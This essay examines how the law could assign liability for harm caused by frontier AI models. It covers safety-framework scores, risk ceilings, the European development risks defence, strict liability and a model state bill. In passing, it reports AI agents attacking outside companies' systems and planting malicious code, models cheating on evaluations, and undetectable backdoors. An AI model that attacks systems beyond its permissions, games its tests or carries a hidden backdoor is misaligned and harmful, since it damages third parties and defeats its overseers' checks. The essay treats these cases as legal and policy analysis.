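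In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 developers' published safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A policy that combined the best provision for each criterion from across the 12 would have scored 54 per cent.

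The median is a rough measure of what a typical developer promises, and the 54 per cent figure is a rough measure of the best existing promises combined. No developer came near 54 per cent. If the policies reflected conduct, all 12 developers would have failed a test of best available practice, even one limited to methods already in use somewhere. The industry would therefore not find this standard easy to meet, at least at first.

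Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the policies are imperfect evidence of conduct. A company may do more or less than it promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety document, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The comparison also used a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026, and SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, which came third.

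Combining the best provisions raises the score much more in some areas than in others. The combination scores 75 per cent on governance, such as audits and the division of responsibilities, but only 39 per cent on analysing risks and deciding how much to accept. No company scored above 30 per cent on measures to keep a model from escaping its developer's control, and nine scored 10 per cent or less. Best available practice would thus require much more of developers in governance than in the areas where their methods are weakest.

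A more recent comparison, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), also found wide differences. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, and seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports overall grades of C+ for Anthropic and C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades cover governance and transparency as well as technical work, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that they do not certify how safely any model performs.

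The two comparisons rank some companies differently. Google DeepMind ranked above Meta in the index, but Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, at 21 per cent to 20, because its policy contained firmer commitments. If careful assessors can't agree which of two companies is better, a jury would probably hear equally qualified experts disagree about what the best practice was.

Companies also disagree about how much danger is too much. Developers told the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that they would not release unsafe models. According to the Society for Computers and Law's website, the evidence in *Guardrails for growth* showed that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. In the policies that Stelling and colleagues studied, OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured,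 or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI's threshold for certain kinds of misuse was just over 100 deaths or $1 billion. No company stated what probability of such harm it would accept.

Some of these thresholds also depended on competitors, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies allowed them to judge their safeguards partly against those of other companies. Anthropic reasoned that it might lower its requirements if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model without similar safeguards, because its own model would then add little risk. If every developer reasoned this way, the total risk could keep growing.

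Best available practice would partly prevent this. A safeguard that one company has used remains possible after its competitors abandon it, so a prosecutor could still cite it. But the standard would not stop a company from releasing a more dangerous model with the same safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Those promises would not count towards best available practice, because a pause is not a precaution for running a model.

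### Adding a ceiling on residual risk

Parliament could close this gap by allowing courts to acquit a developer only if it followed best available practice and the residual risk was below a stated limit. Safety regulators already use such limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for instance, generally regards a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public, even if the activity is useful and nobody can make it safer.

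Developers sometimes set their own limits. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, as its vice-president Tom Duff Gordon put it, "it hadn't progressed enough with alignment". OpenAI could decide that the model was not good enough without first showing that a better method existed. But a more confident company could have set a different limit, and AISI does not impose one. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told the same parliamentary hearing that the institute does not certify, approve or reject models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

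The committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, the first being the lack of defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. It wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept, using technical evidence from AISI, because ministers answer to Parliament. This division of work is sensible because experts can estimate a risk but have no special authority to decide that other people should bear it.

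Ministers would have to specify the kind of harm, its probability, the period and whose conduct counts. A limit for each developer would not limit the total. If ten developers each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

A ceiling on risk also requires the court to consider the probability of harm, which it could ignore when the test was best available practice. Suppose the limit is a 0.1 per cent chance of a £200 million loss, and the developer knows only that the chance is between 0.01 and 5 per cent. If the developer must prove that the chance was below the limit, it can't, and its only safe course is not to run the model. If the prosecution must prove that the chance was above the limit, it can't either, and the ceiling has no effect.

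The ceiling works better if ministers set it in terms of expected loss and the developer can limit the damage. Suppose the ceiling is £50,000. With a possible loss of £200 million, the expected loss is between £20,000 and £10 million, so the developer can't show that it complied. If it restricts the model's permissions so that the worst possible loss is £1 million, the expected loss is between £100 and £50,000, which is within the ceiling even at the highest probability in the range. The developer then needs to prove only that the restrictions hold and that the probability range is sound.

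This would let developers run models for many ordinary tasks, but it would not help with tasks that require dangerous access. Requiring developers to prove that the risk is below a ceiling would in effect ban those tasks until someone can measure the risk.

Some developers have suggested limiting how capable models become instead. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to base common limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token of text. Developers would promise to stay within the limits until they could better understand and monitor their models. Perplexity is much easier to measure than the chance of a disaster, so a court could tell whether a developer had kept its promise. But a model's perplexity is the same whether it runs on an isolated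 computer or controls a hospital's systems. A limit strict enough to make the hospital safe could prohibit many harmless uses, while a looser one could endanger patients.

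## Known defects that cannot be detected: the development risks defence

A developer that says nobody could have found the fault in its model is using a defence that European product liability law has recognised, within limits, since 1985. *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) made producers liable for harm caused by defective products even if they had not been careless. Under Article 6, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Article 7(e), known as the development risks defence, excuses a producer who proves that scientific and technical knowledge, when the product went on the market, did not "enable the existence of the defect to be discovered".

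The wording of the defence does not make clear whether the producer must have been unable to discover that such defects occur at all, or only that the particular item that hurt someone had one. AI developers know that models can be misaligned, meaning disposed to act against their developers' intentions, but they cannot establish whether a given model is. Whether the defence could ever help them depends largely on which reading is right.

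### Why the law excuses unknown dangers

The reform followed the scandal over thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it, according to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026). The High Court's *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), a judgment about infected blood, recounts how the defence came into the Directive. The European Commission's first draft would have made producers liable even for dangers nobody could have known about. In 1979 an advisory committee objected that insuring against unforeseeable risks would probably be expensive and could discourage innovation. Later that year, the Commission pointed out that excluding these risks would make consumers "bear the risk of the unknown".

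The governments compromised by adopting the defence but letting each country drop it. Finland and Luxembourg dropped it entirely, and Spain did so for medicines and food. Elsewhere, the maker of a drug like thalidomide might still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the danger, even though thalidomide had prompted the reform. Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research foundation that studied the defence's economic effects for the Commission in the early 2000s, found that producers in Europe still made rather limited use of it.

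### Whose knowledge counts

Britain put the defence into section 4(1)(e) of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but changed the wording. Under the Act, the defence depends on whether "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered the defect. The Commission took Britain to court over the change, arguing that comparing a producer with others in the same trade would turn strict liability into liability for negligence, because a company could escape liability by doing what careful competitors did.

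The Commission lost its case in the European Court of Justice, *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The judges noted that the Act told British courts to follow the Directive, and that no British court had yet done otherwise. They also explained that the Directive requires the producer to prove that even the most advanced knowledge accessible in any industry when the product went into circulation would not have revealed the defect. The producer's own knowledge and its competitors' usual practice do not matter.

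The Advocate General, who advises the court, thought that a single expert's warning could make a risk foreseeable even if every other expert disagreed. He made an exception for knowledge that had no real chance of reaching the producer, such as research that an academic in Manchuria had published only in a local Chinese journal. This exception is probably narrower now, because digital search was still at an early stage in 1997, as Mondaq points out.

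Mr Justice Burton, who decided the blood case, suggested that a more modern version of the exception would be unpublished research that a company keeps in its own laboratory. AI developers likewise hold much of the best evidence about frontier models in private test records. If one developer discovered a new danger and did not publish it, its competitors could still use the defence. The developer itself should not be able to, because it plainly had access to its own findings. The rule therefore gives the industry an incentive to publish less, because the less each developer publishes, the longer the others can use the defence.

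A producer also cannot use the defence merely because nobody had looked for the defect. In *Abouzaid v Mothercare* (2000), an elastic strap on a pushchair accessory sprang back and injured a boy's eye. Mothercare argued that nobody had reported such an accident before. The Court of Appeal rejected the defence because a simple test would have revealed the danger, and accident reports are not scientific or technical knowledge. An AI developer would have the same difficulty if it had not run a known test that would have exposed its model's behaviour. A rule based on best available practice is different because it depends on what precautions a developer could take, not on what anyone could know.

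### The infected blood

In the blood case, 114 people had caught hepatitis C from transfusions received in or after March 1988. Doctors had known since the 1970s that donated blood sometimes carried a form of hepatitis other than types A and B, but they did not usually tell patients. Researchers identified the virus only in the late 1980s, and British blood centres did not begin routine screening until September 1991.

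Even the first screening test missed many infections. It caught about 90 per cent of donations carrying the most common British strain, but only about 30 per cent of those carrying other strains. If the common strain made up 40 per cent of infections, as later guidance estimated, the test would have caught:

(0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.3) = 54%

The blood authority argued that it could not have discovered the infection in the particular bags each claimant received. It pointed to another defence in the Directive, Article 7(b), which covers producers whose product became defective only after leaving their hands. "Defect" there has to mean a defect in the individual item, so the authority said it should mean the same in Article 7(e). The claimants replied that everyone in the field knew some blood was infected, and that a known danger cannot be a development risk.

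Mr Justice Burton did not think the wording settled the question, so he decided it based on the Directive's purpose. The defence protected producers against unknown risks so that liability would not discourage innovation. He held that once the risk is known, the producer "continues to produce and supply at his own risk", even if nobody can tell which items are dangerous. The blood authority was liable even though it could not stop supplying hospitals.

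He allowed that an occasional faulty item could qualify for the defence "once", if the problem was previously unknown. After knowledge of the problem became accessible, no producer could use the defence for it.

He also held that the blood was defective, because patients were entitled to expect clean blood and nobody had asked them to accept a risk of infection. He considered it irrelevant whether the infection was avoidable, what better tests would have cost, or how useful transfusions are. Later High Court judges disagreed. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), both about artificial hips, they held that a court may consider such matters when it decides whether a product is defective. Those rulings would help the developer of a useful model to argue that the model was not defective, but they did not widen the development risks defence.

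### Courts that agreed and disagreed

The German Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar conclusion in 1995, after a reusable bottle of mineral water exploded because of a crack that nobody could have discovered. The court accepted that such cracks were inevitable despite all reasonable precautions, but refused the defence because people had long known that reusable bottles of fizzy drink could be dangerous. Some lawyers read the decision as limiting the defence to faults in a product's design. Mr Justice Burton thought the main point was that the danger was known, and said he would disagree with the court if it had meant to exclude manufacturing faults.

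An Amsterdam court took the opposite view in *Scholten v Sanquin* (1999). Scholten, a patient, had received blood infected with HIV. The donor had given it soon after infection, when the usual tests could not detect the virus, and a newer test was not yet ready for screening. The court found the blood defective but allowed the blood bank's defence, because the bank could not in practice have detected the virus in that donation. Mr Justice Burton was not persuaded by the decision, partly because it was unclear whether anyone had argued before the Dutch court that a known risk falls outside the defence.

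Australia's Federal Court also allowed the defence in 2000, in a case about oysters that carried hepatitis A. People knew that oysters could carry the virus, but nobody could have found it in the particular oysters sold. Under the Australian statute, the defence depended on whether anyone could have discovered "that defect", which refers more clearly to the individual item than the European text does. The current Australian Consumer Law uses almost the same words, so a developer sued for compensation in Australia might have a better chance with this defence than it would in England or Germany.

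The English and German reading fits the purpose of strict liability better. A blood service that knows some donations are infected can set money aside for the victims, even if it cannot tell which donations are infected. If the defence covered every fault that inspectors cannot find, producers would escape liability for many of the accidents in which fault is hardest to prove. The Directive does not make liability depend on blame, so it is not enough that the Dutch blood bank could have done nothing more, even though this makes the Dutch result intuitively appealing.

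### Is a misaligned model like an infected bag?

An AI developer seems to be in the same position as the blood authority, because it knows that some models are misaligned and that its tests catch only some of them. If its model attacked another company's systems, a court that followed the English and German decisions would reject the defence, while a court that followed the Dutch one might accept it if the developer proved that no available test would have revealed the model's tendency to attack.

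Suppose a dishonest contractor plants a backdoor in a developer's model, of the kind that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues described in 2022, which no feasible test could find. The developer would have an excellent defence under the Dutch approach but probably none under the English approach, because researchers had already published the possibility.

But unlike bags of blood, most of which were clean, copies of a model are identical, so if one copy of Astra has a dangerous tendency, they all do. A misaligned model is therefore more like a drug with a harmful side effect than a bad batch of the drug. Its developer could argue that each new model is a new product, and that nobody can know about a defect in a product that has only just been made.

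This argument is weak because developers build successive models by similar methods, and the same problems recur, such as the cheating that AISI found in every model it checked from OpenAI and Anthropic. In this respect, a new model from either company is like one more donation from a group of donors known to carry the virus. The developer may have good reason to think it has removed the problem, as OpenAI did when Astra never attacked its decoy system, but this shows that the developer took care, and the danger is still known.

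The developer could also argue that the risk is not known because nobody knows how large it is. The blood case suggests that this argument would fail, because everyone in the case accepted that the risk was known even though its size was uncertain. Britain's leading expert on transfusion believed in 1986 that about 3 per cent of recipients became infected. After screening began, the figure was between 0.05 and 1 per cent, so his estimate was between 3 and 60 times the later figure.

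### How specific the knowledge must be

Any danger counts as known if it is described vaguely enough. Before thalidomide, everyone knew that drugs could have side effects. If such general knowledge were enough to defeat the defence, it would never protect any producer, but it would protect almost all of them if they had to know in advance which item would hurt which person. The table shows how the level of detail required would affect a developer whose agent attacked another company's software soon after Astra's release.

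| Description of the risk | What people knew at the time | Should the risk count as known? |
|---|---|---|
| A computer program may cause harm that nobody intended | Decades of software failures | No, because this is true of nearly all software |
| A capable agent may attack systems that it has no permission to enter | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | Yes |
| This model may plant malicious code in other people's software when it is stuck | AISI had not yet published its findings on Astra | Yes, because it is one form of the danger in the row above |
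| This copy of the model will attack this company today | Nobody could know this | The question does not arise on the English reading, which requires knowledge only of the general danger |

The blood case supports drawing the line at the second row. Doctors knew that transfusions could transmit another form of hepatitis long before anyone had identified the virus, and that was enough for the risk to count as known. By analogy, a developer can know that agents sometimes attack other people's systems without knowing what in their training causes it.

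The Advocate General's opinion in the British case suggests a reason for drawing the line there. He said that producers must bear foreseeable risks because they can protect themselves by taking precautions, doing more research or buying insurance. A developer that knows agents attack outside systems can restrict their network access, and an insurer can work out what kind of losses to cover. Knowing only that "software can cause harm" does not help with either. A risk should count as known once people can describe it well enough to act on it in these ways.

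Some AI harms would still be unknown. Suppose a voice assistant's way of speaking turned out to damage some children's hearing, and no published research had suggested this was possible. The defect would be a real development risk until someone published the finding. But researchers have already written about deception, sabotage, cheating and unauthorised attacks by AI models, so a developer whose model did one of these things could rarely claim that the danger was unknown.

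### The new European Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 Directive for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "9 December", which left products released on that day under neither Directive. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026. The new Directive expressly covers software. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), this includes software supplied through the cloud, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers.

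The new defence, in Article 11(1)(e), still depends on the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. But the producer must now show that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". That period lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates for the product.

Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027, researchers publish a method in March that reveals a dangerous tendency in it, and the model injures someone in June. Under the 1985 Directive, only the state of knowledge in January matters, so the developer may have a defence. Under the new Directive, the defence should fail because the developer could still have updated the model after March.

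A developer might argue that the word "or" lets it choose the earlier date. But knowledge seldom disappears, so a defect that nobody could discover during the whole period of control would normally have been undiscoverable at the start as well. The reference to the whole period would therefore add nothing unless the developer also had to account for what people learned later.

Claimants also get more help with proof. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that one is likely, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the producer rebuts the presumption. A developer that refuses to disclose relevant evidence faces a similar presumption. The opacity of a frontier model would therefore often count against its developer, much as it would under a procedures defence with a reversed burden of proof.

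The Directive covers only some of the harm that AI models do. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it to recover its losses from OpenAI. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and damage to data that they do not use for work at all. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

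Member states may still drop the development risks defence under Article 18. A state that already excludes it can keep its rule by notifying the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that wants a new exclusion must limit it to specific categories of products, justify it in the public interest and show that it is proportionate. It must also wait up to six months for a possible opinion from the Commission. A government could try to exclude frontier models on the ground that their developers know about the general danger and profit from taking that risk.

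The deadline for putting the Directive into national law is also 9 December 2026. The Directive applies to all member states and to Northern Ireland, but not to Great Britain, as Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* explains. Directives bind governments, so a claimant in a country that misses the deadline could not sue a private developer under the new rules. The court would have to apply existing national law and interpret it, as far as possible, to fit the Directive. Models already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, at least until their developers change them so much that the law treats them as new products.

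### The British review

Great Britain may end up with similar rules. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, is reviewing product liability with digital products in mind. One aim listed in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) is to enable insurers to price the risks of new technologies properly. The law firm Freshfields quotes another passage, in which the Commission describes AI as "opaque even to experts or AI developers".

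The consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability*, the provisional proposals would extend the 1987 Act to software and AI systems and keep the existing defences, with changes to make them work for digital products. Weightmans' *Product Liability Shake Up On The Horizon* (2026) reports that the commissioners had earlier asked whether to amend the development risks defence because producers can update some products after sale. A final report is due in late 2027, after which the government will decide whether to legislate.

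The most unusual proposal applies when a defect is exceptionally difficult to prove. The producer would have to either accept the alleged defect and pay damages, which start at 50 per cent and can be adjusted by the court, or contest the claim. If it contested the claim, the court would presume a defect unless the producer disproved it. This would suit AI quite well, because neither side may be able to explain why a model acted as it did. A developer that was not confident in its evidence could share the loss instead of contesting the claim.

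### What people are entitled to expect from AI

Under both the old and new Directives, a court considers the development risks defence only after finding the product defective, so a developer may do better to argue that its model was as safe as people were entitled to expect. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, made a related argument about American law in July 2026.

Under the American Law Institute's current summary of product liability law, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the manufacturer was. Geistfeld thinks this works badly for AI safety measures. An airbag's designer intends it to inflate when certain physical triggers occur. If it does, it has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is still hurt. But an AI safety measure usually has an aim such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Any harm it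 fails to prevent is a departure from what the developer intended, so the developer is strictly liable for it. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalises developers for adding safety measures that reduce harm without eliminating it.

He would instead ask whether the product proved more dangerous than consumers expected, which he considers the original basis of strict product liability in America. Consumers who have been adequately warned do not expect a product to be risk-free, so a model that caused harm would not be defective just because its safety measures had failed once.

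A court might avoid the perfection tax without going so far. It could treat the design of a safety measure as the code and training the developer chose, rather than the result the developer hoped for. Courts do not treat an airbag designer's hope that nobody will be hurt as the design. But Geistfeld is right that the design and the hoped-for result are harder to separate in AI, because nobody fully specifies how a trained model should behave in each situation.

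His approach works less well for people who never received the warning. Mr Justice Burton accepted that a known danger might not make a product defective if the public fully understood and accepted it. This did not help the authority in the blood case, because the doctors knew about hepatitis but the patients did not. AI developers publish their models' failures in long system cards that specialists read. A patient in a hospital that uses the model has probably not read one, and a company that the model attacks may not even be a customer, so a warning to customers is a poor reason to expect outsiders to accept the danger.

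### From compensation to crime

The blood authority had to pay whether or not it had behaved badly, and the claimants carefully avoided accusing it of negligence. The authority had to keep supplying hospitals, and it was reasonable for the supplier of the blood, rather than the patients, to bear the cost of infections. Convicting the authority of a crime for the same conduct would have been much harder to justify.

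The usual reasons for strict product liability apply only partly to criminal law. Marks & Clerk report two reasons given by the Law Commission, that manufacturers can spread losses through insurance and prices, and that injured people find it hard to obtain evidence. The second is also a reason for reversing the burden of proof in a criminal trial. But a company cannot spread a conviction across its customers, and English law generally does not let it insure against a criminal fine. The Law Commission's option of paying half the damages also has no criminal equivalent, because a court cannot partly convict a developer when it is unsure of the developer's guilt.

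Knowing about a risk also matters differently in the two areas of law. In product liability, the producer of a defective product loses the development risks defence once the danger is known, however valuable the product is. In criminal law, it matters whether the developer had a good reason to take the risk. Blood transfusions, for example, saved many lives even when some of the blood was infected. If a developer would lose this defence, that is therefore a reason to make it pay compensation, but not enough to show that it deserves punishment.

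Parliament could still borrow the European standard of knowledge for a failure-to-prevent offence. A developer could not then plead ignorance of a danger that AISI or another laboratory had already reported. But Parliament should not make the development risks defence the only defence. Most serious kinds of AI misbehaviour are already known, so almost any developer whose model caused the specified harm would be guilty, however good its precautions were. Adding this defence to one of reasonable precautions would make little difference, because a developer cannot reasonably be expected to guard against a danger that nobody could have known about.

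## Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Product liability still requires a defect in the model. American tort law drops that requirement too for a few activities, such as blasting. Someone who blasts rock must pay for the damage even if the explosives worked as intended and the crew was as careful as possible. If the law treated frontier AI the same way, a developer would have to pay for the harm its model caused whether or not its safety procedures were adequate, so courts would not have to decide whether they were.

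### From a burst reservoir to the Restatements

In 1860 John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, but in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords made him pay. He had put his land to a "non-natural" use by bringing onto it something likely to do damage if it escaped.

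English courts later narrowed the rule. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), the House of Lords refused to compensate an inspector hurt by an explosion inside a munitions factory, because nothing dangerous had escaped from the premises. Australia's High Court absorbed the rule into negligence in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994). Australian judges therefore have no such rule to extend to AI, and Parliament would have to create one.

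American courts kept the rule and applied it to abnormally dangerous activities. The American Law Institute summarises their decisions in its Restatements. Under section 520 of the second Restatement of tort law (1977), a judge weighs six factors, and no single one is decisive. Under section 20 of the third (2010), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and is not in common usage.

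*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990) explains why strict liability depends so much on whether care can prevent accidents. A railway tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic chemical, in a yard near Chicago. About 3,000 people had to leave their homes. The company that ran the yard spent nearly $1 million on decontamination and sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability because acrylonitrile does not corrode tank cars. Someone had probably failed to maintain or inspect this one, and the threat of a negligence claim is enough to make people maintain and inspect their cars.

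Posner thought that strict liability was for accidents that care cannot prevent. Strict liability gives people a reason to move the activity, change it or do less of it. His model case was from 1822, when a balloonist landed in a New York vegetable garden and a crowd trampled the crops. The balloonist could not steer, however careful he was, but he could have chosen not to fly near the city.

### Training, internal use and release

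Renee Henson, a law professor at the University of Missouri, was among the first to apply the six factors to AI. Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) argues that some uses of AI would count as abnormally dangerous. The table applies the factors to three things a frontier developer does.

| Factor in section 520 | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm to people, land or goods | Low if the model stays in a sealed environment | Higher if agents can reach outside systems | Depends on the access that customers give it |
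| Harm likely to be great | Only if the model gets out or someone steals it | Possible, since many agents may act together | Possible, since many copies may fail together |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Isolation removes most of it | Isolation helps, but some work needs network access | Yes, for tasks that require dangerous access |
| Not a matter of common usage | Yes, since few companies can afford it | Yes, for the most capable models | Disputed |
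| Inappropriate to the place | The site of the data centre hardly matters | Arguably, if hacking tests run on a connected network | Depends on the customer |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Hard to judge before anyone uses the model | Hard to judge, since much of it is research | Varies greatly between uses |

Training is the weakest candidate for strict liability. A developer can remove most of the danger with ordinary care by keeping the model isolated, and Posner would have left such a case to negligence. The main exception is theft of the model, because AI companies may be unable to keep out hackers who work for a government.

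*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), by Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School, calls the Hugging Face incident, which arose from internal use, a "perfect example". By the time the paper appeared in July, reporters had linked OpenAI's test to at least four breaches, and OpenAI had taken nearly a week to realise it was responsible. But Porcaro also says OpenAI ran the test with few safeguards. If so, the incident resembles the leaking tank car more than the balloon, since better isolation might have prevented it, and a victim could sue in negligence. Strict liability would matter more if agents broke out of a test that the developer had isolated well.

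The stolen data raises another difficulty because section 20 covers only physical harm. Porcaro acknowledges this but thinks courts might extend the rule, especially where a cyberattack also causes physical damage. If a model disabled a hospital's computers and killed patients, the deaths would meet the existing requirement of physical harm.

Release is the activity that most plausibly creates a risk that care cannot remove, but it may fail the requirement that the activity not be in common usage. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has argued for strict liability since 2024, thinks that training and deployment are clearly uncommon because they need so much computing power. But the Institute's commentary on section 20 treats electric wires and gas mains as being in common usage, even though a single company may run them, because they are everywhere in the community. A judge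 could apply the same reasoning to a model with hundreds of millions of users.

Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, who defends negligence as the main rule for AI, expects this obstacle to grow. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he predicts that dangerous capabilities will spread as more companies learn to build such models. He adds that courts have generally refused to apply this form of strict liability to sellers of dangerous products, such as guns, when a buyer uses them to do harm. This would help a developer whose customers misuse its model. It would help less if the developer runs the model on its own servers and the model attacks someone unprompted, because the developer is then carrying on the dangerous activity itself.

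The claimant would also have to persuade a judge that the risk remaining after reasonable care is "highly significant", and nobody can measure that risk for a frontier model. Uncertainty about the model could therefore protect the developer, although it counts against the developer when the burden of proof is reversed.

Henson would revise the test for AI by dropping the factors about common usage and place and putting more weight on harms that nobody can foresee even with reasonable care. Her main example is a health-care tool that favoured white patients over Black patients when it selected people for extra care. This example does not support her proposal well, because care could reduce the risk. Obermeyer and colleagues, who studied a tool of this kind in 2019, traced the bias to its use of past medical spending as a measure of illness. Choosing a different measure removed most of the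 bias.

### Care levels and activity levels

The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) why the choice of rule matters even if everyone takes proper care. Drivers can reduce accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less. A court hearing a negligence claim looks at how carefully someone drove and seldom considers whether the trip was worthwhile. Under strict liability, drivers pay for any accident they cause, so they have a reason to skip trips that are worth less to them than the risk they create.

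Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer £30 million before safety costs. Without precautions, the expected harm to other people is £100 million. Precautions costing £10 million cut this to £40 million, so they are well worth taking. Under negligence, a developer that takes them owes nothing for the remaining harm. Its expected gain, in millions of pounds, is:

30 − 10 = 20

Under strict liability, it also pays for the remaining harm:

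30 − 10 − 40 = −20

The developer therefore releases the model under negligence but not under strict liability. If nobody else benefits from the model, strict liability gives the better result, because release would impose £40 million of expected harm on the public to earn the developer £20 million.

Now suppose that release also brings £60 million of benefit to people who do not pay the developer for it, such as patients who receive a drug that scientists discovered with the model's help. The total value of release becomes:

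30 + 60 − 10 − 40 = 40

The developer still expects to lose £20 million under strict liability, so it holds back a model it should release. In this example, strict liability leads to the right decision if the benefit to others is below £20 million, and negligence leads to the right decision if the benefit is above that.

Ramakrishnan makes this his main objection, because a technology with so many uses probably benefits many people who never pay for it. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replies that governments should reward such benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes rather than by letting developers impose risks on others for free. In the example, any payment above £20 million that depended on release would be enough.

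But a developer also makes thousands of smaller decisions about what its model will do, and a general subsidy does not correct those. Ramakrishnan gives the example of questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Suppose answering them earns the developer £1 million, is worth £20 million to users and causes £5 million of expected harm, because a few people use the answers to hurt themselves. A developer that must pay for the harm will train the model to refuse, even if the government subsidises the company as a whole. Only a payment tied to those answers would change its decision, and no government could run a scheme that detailed.

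The objection is weaker if strict liability covers only dangerous capabilities, such as designing pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could separate these from other capabilities. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker break in or help the owner fix them. A court would have to weigh the risks of that capability against its benefits to decide whether it is abnormally dangerous, much as it does in negligence cases.

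All this assumes that a court applying negligence looks only at precautions. Weil defends that assumption in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, an unpublished paper from July 2026. He argues that if current science can neither predict nor prevent a model's behaviour, the court cannot identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that going ahead with an activity can itself be negligent. In *Lance v Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also expects juries to have little sympathy for a developer that released a dangerous model and then argued that it could not have made the model safer.

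Ramakrishnan is probably right about the law, and a court that examined the release itself could reach the right answer in both versions of the example. But it would have to estimate the expected harm and the benefit to others, and it has no reliable figure for either. Under strict liability, the court only has to value harm that has already happened. The developer estimates the harm beforehand, and it knows more about the model than anyone else. But under this simpler rule, nobody takes the benefits to others into account.

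### A model bill

On 24 July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a bill written by Alex Tsalidis for American states to adopt. Judges would not have to decide whether frontier AI meets the Restatement tests, because section 5 declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be abnormally dangerous. The main reasons given in the section 2 findings are that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk and that a few companies profit from creating it.

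Section 3 limits the bill to catastrophic harm, which means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Deaths and injuries count together if they result from one event or from a single developer's models over 12 months. A frontier developer is a company that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and controls a general-purpose model capable of causing such harm. Each state could change the 10²⁶ figure.

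Under section 4, a developer cannot plead that its model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Section 5 makes the developer liable for all catastrophic harm the model causes, without proof of fault. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, a victim can recover the whole sum from any of them, and that developer can claim a share from the others. A developer that publishes its model's parameters is liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable harm from any copy or modified version.

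Section 6 exempts customers, distributors, cloud providers and universities, among others, unless they are under common managerial control with a frontier developer. Section 7 gives victims six years from discovering the injury to sue, alone or as a class. It overrides contracts that would force victims into arbitration or make a customer cover the developer's liability. The state's attorney general can also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, or more if the harm involves critical infrastructure.

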